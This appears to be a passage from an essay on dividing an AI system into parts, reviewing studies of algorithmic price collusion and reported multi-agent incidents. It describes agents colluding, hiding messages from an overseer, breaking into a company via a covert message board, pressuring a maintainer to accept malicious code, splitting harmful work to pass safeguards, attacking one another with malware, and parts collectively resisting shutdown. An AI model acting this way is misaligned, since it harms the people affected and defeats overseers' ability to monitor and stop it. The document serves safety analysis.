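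Standard Oil is the corporate precedent for collusion, because the companies it was split into hardly competed while they had the same shareholders. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI agents get better at communicating. But greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals go against what people want.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

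Competitors can keep prices high without discussing them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied this with simulated firms whose prices were set by programs using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. In the main experiment, two firms chose among 15 prices. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given what both firms had charged in the previous period, and updated one entry after every period. The programs could not communicate, started with no information about the market and were not instructed to collude.

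The researchers measured the outcome as

profit gain = (π − πᶜ) / (πᵐ − πᶜ),

where π is the firms' average profit, πᶜ is their profit under competition and πᵐ is their profit if a monopolist set both prices. They tried many settings of the learning method, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. It was smaller with three or four firms, but still substantial.

When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old level. A firm that undercut its rival therefore gained briefly and lost afterwards. This suggests that prices were not high simply because the programs had learned badly. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the profit gain fell to 16%. It was also small when the programs could not remember earlier prices and so could not punish a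 cut. The experiment's main weakness is that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down.

Some evidence comes from real markets. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. According to a 2020 working paper that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and 9% across all markets with any competition. Stations chose whether to adopt the software, so this comparison is less controlled than a simulation.

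Language models don't need the long training period to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents a similar market for 300 periods and told each to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. In one version of the instructions, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they added that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, and the first produced profits close to a monopolist's.

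The agents' notes suggested that they wanted to avoid a price war. To check whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers stopped the simulation at various points, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agents then set higher prices, so the concern in their notes was at least part of the cause.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopolist. A consolidated system that ran both firms for profit would presumably charge 1.92. Dividing it into two such agents would therefore lower the price by 0.13, whereas real competition would lower it by 0.45, so collusion would remove about 71% of the benefit of division. But in some of the GPT-4 runs, prices rose above the monopoly level, so customers would have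 been better off with one system.

Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly.

These experiments concern money and weren't designed to test whether AI systems would cover up each other's dangerous behaviour, but a similar truce is possible. Two systems that could report each other might both stay silent, because each would expect the other to retaliate. They might also communicate in secret. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Fragments of one system would share a lot of such knowledge, which would make them harder for an outsider to monitor.

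### Failures that many instances share

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reviews three cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In the first, OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents broke into a software store and used its file names as a hidden message board, where they shared methods of attack. In its reasoning, one agent justified continuing by noting that its peers were already taking part. OpenAI once cleared the message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

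These agents shared an origin but had no common centre, so they resemble the parts of a divided system. If such parts reliably checked each other, at least one agent should have objected. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

The case may exaggerate the problem. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. An agent probably wouldn't have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. More honest agents may never have known about the attack, so the silence of the agents involved is weak evidence about what a typical agent would do.

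In the second case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer who maintained a piece of public software to accept malicious code during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Instances of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. In the third case, human hackers had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and hand them to other copies of Claude. Each task passed the safeguards because the harm was visible only in the campaign as a whole. A misaligned system could exploit the same weakness by spreading its work among several parts.

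Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system can produce bad results even if every component behaves well. Shen and colleagues' finding that teams' work was less ethical than that of single agents supports this.

Anderson concludes that when one instance of a model goes wrong in a situation, others in that situation are likely to go wrong too. Harmful ideas can spread from agent to agent, although a study he cites found this fairly easy to prevent at present. Something in a shared environment, such as a web page or a company's code, could also set off the same failure in every copy that reads it. Cutting off communication between the fragments would stop only the first kind of spread. Anderson therefore recommends that a model's monitor always be a different model, preferably from a different family.

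### How alike should the parts be?

Differences between agents can make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most earlier studies used identical or nearly identical agents. In its model, high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting now. But small differences may not be enough. When Fish and colleagues gave two agents different instructions, the agent with the more profit-minded instructions charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but both still priced above the competitive level.

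Differences between AI agents can also lead them to fight. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents worked on the same code, with instructions to convert it to different languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware. Their goals differed only slightly, and nobody had asked them to attack each other. If they had been running hospitals or power stations, the people who relied on them would have suffered no matter which agent won.

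Ideally, the parts would make different mistakes but have compatible aims. This is hard to arrange, because separate training can change aims as well as skills. The parts' aims must also be compatible with what people want, not just with each other, since copies of a misaligned system already have compatible aims. An operator who knew how to ensure that could have done it for the undivided system. Variety is most useful when the operator is unsure which training method works. The operator could then train the parts by different methods, hoping that at least one would be safe and able to restrain the others.

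A divided system may also be harder to stop. The operator of a system split into ten fragments has to shut down all ten. If each attempt has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 60%, although a single surviving fragment would control fewer resources than the whole did. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each accept correction and still resist it as a group. For example, the part that handles shipping might shut down when asked, but the part that does drug discovery might restart it because it needs a delivery. Before allowing a split, an operator should make sure that they can switch off every part and that no part can switch another back on.
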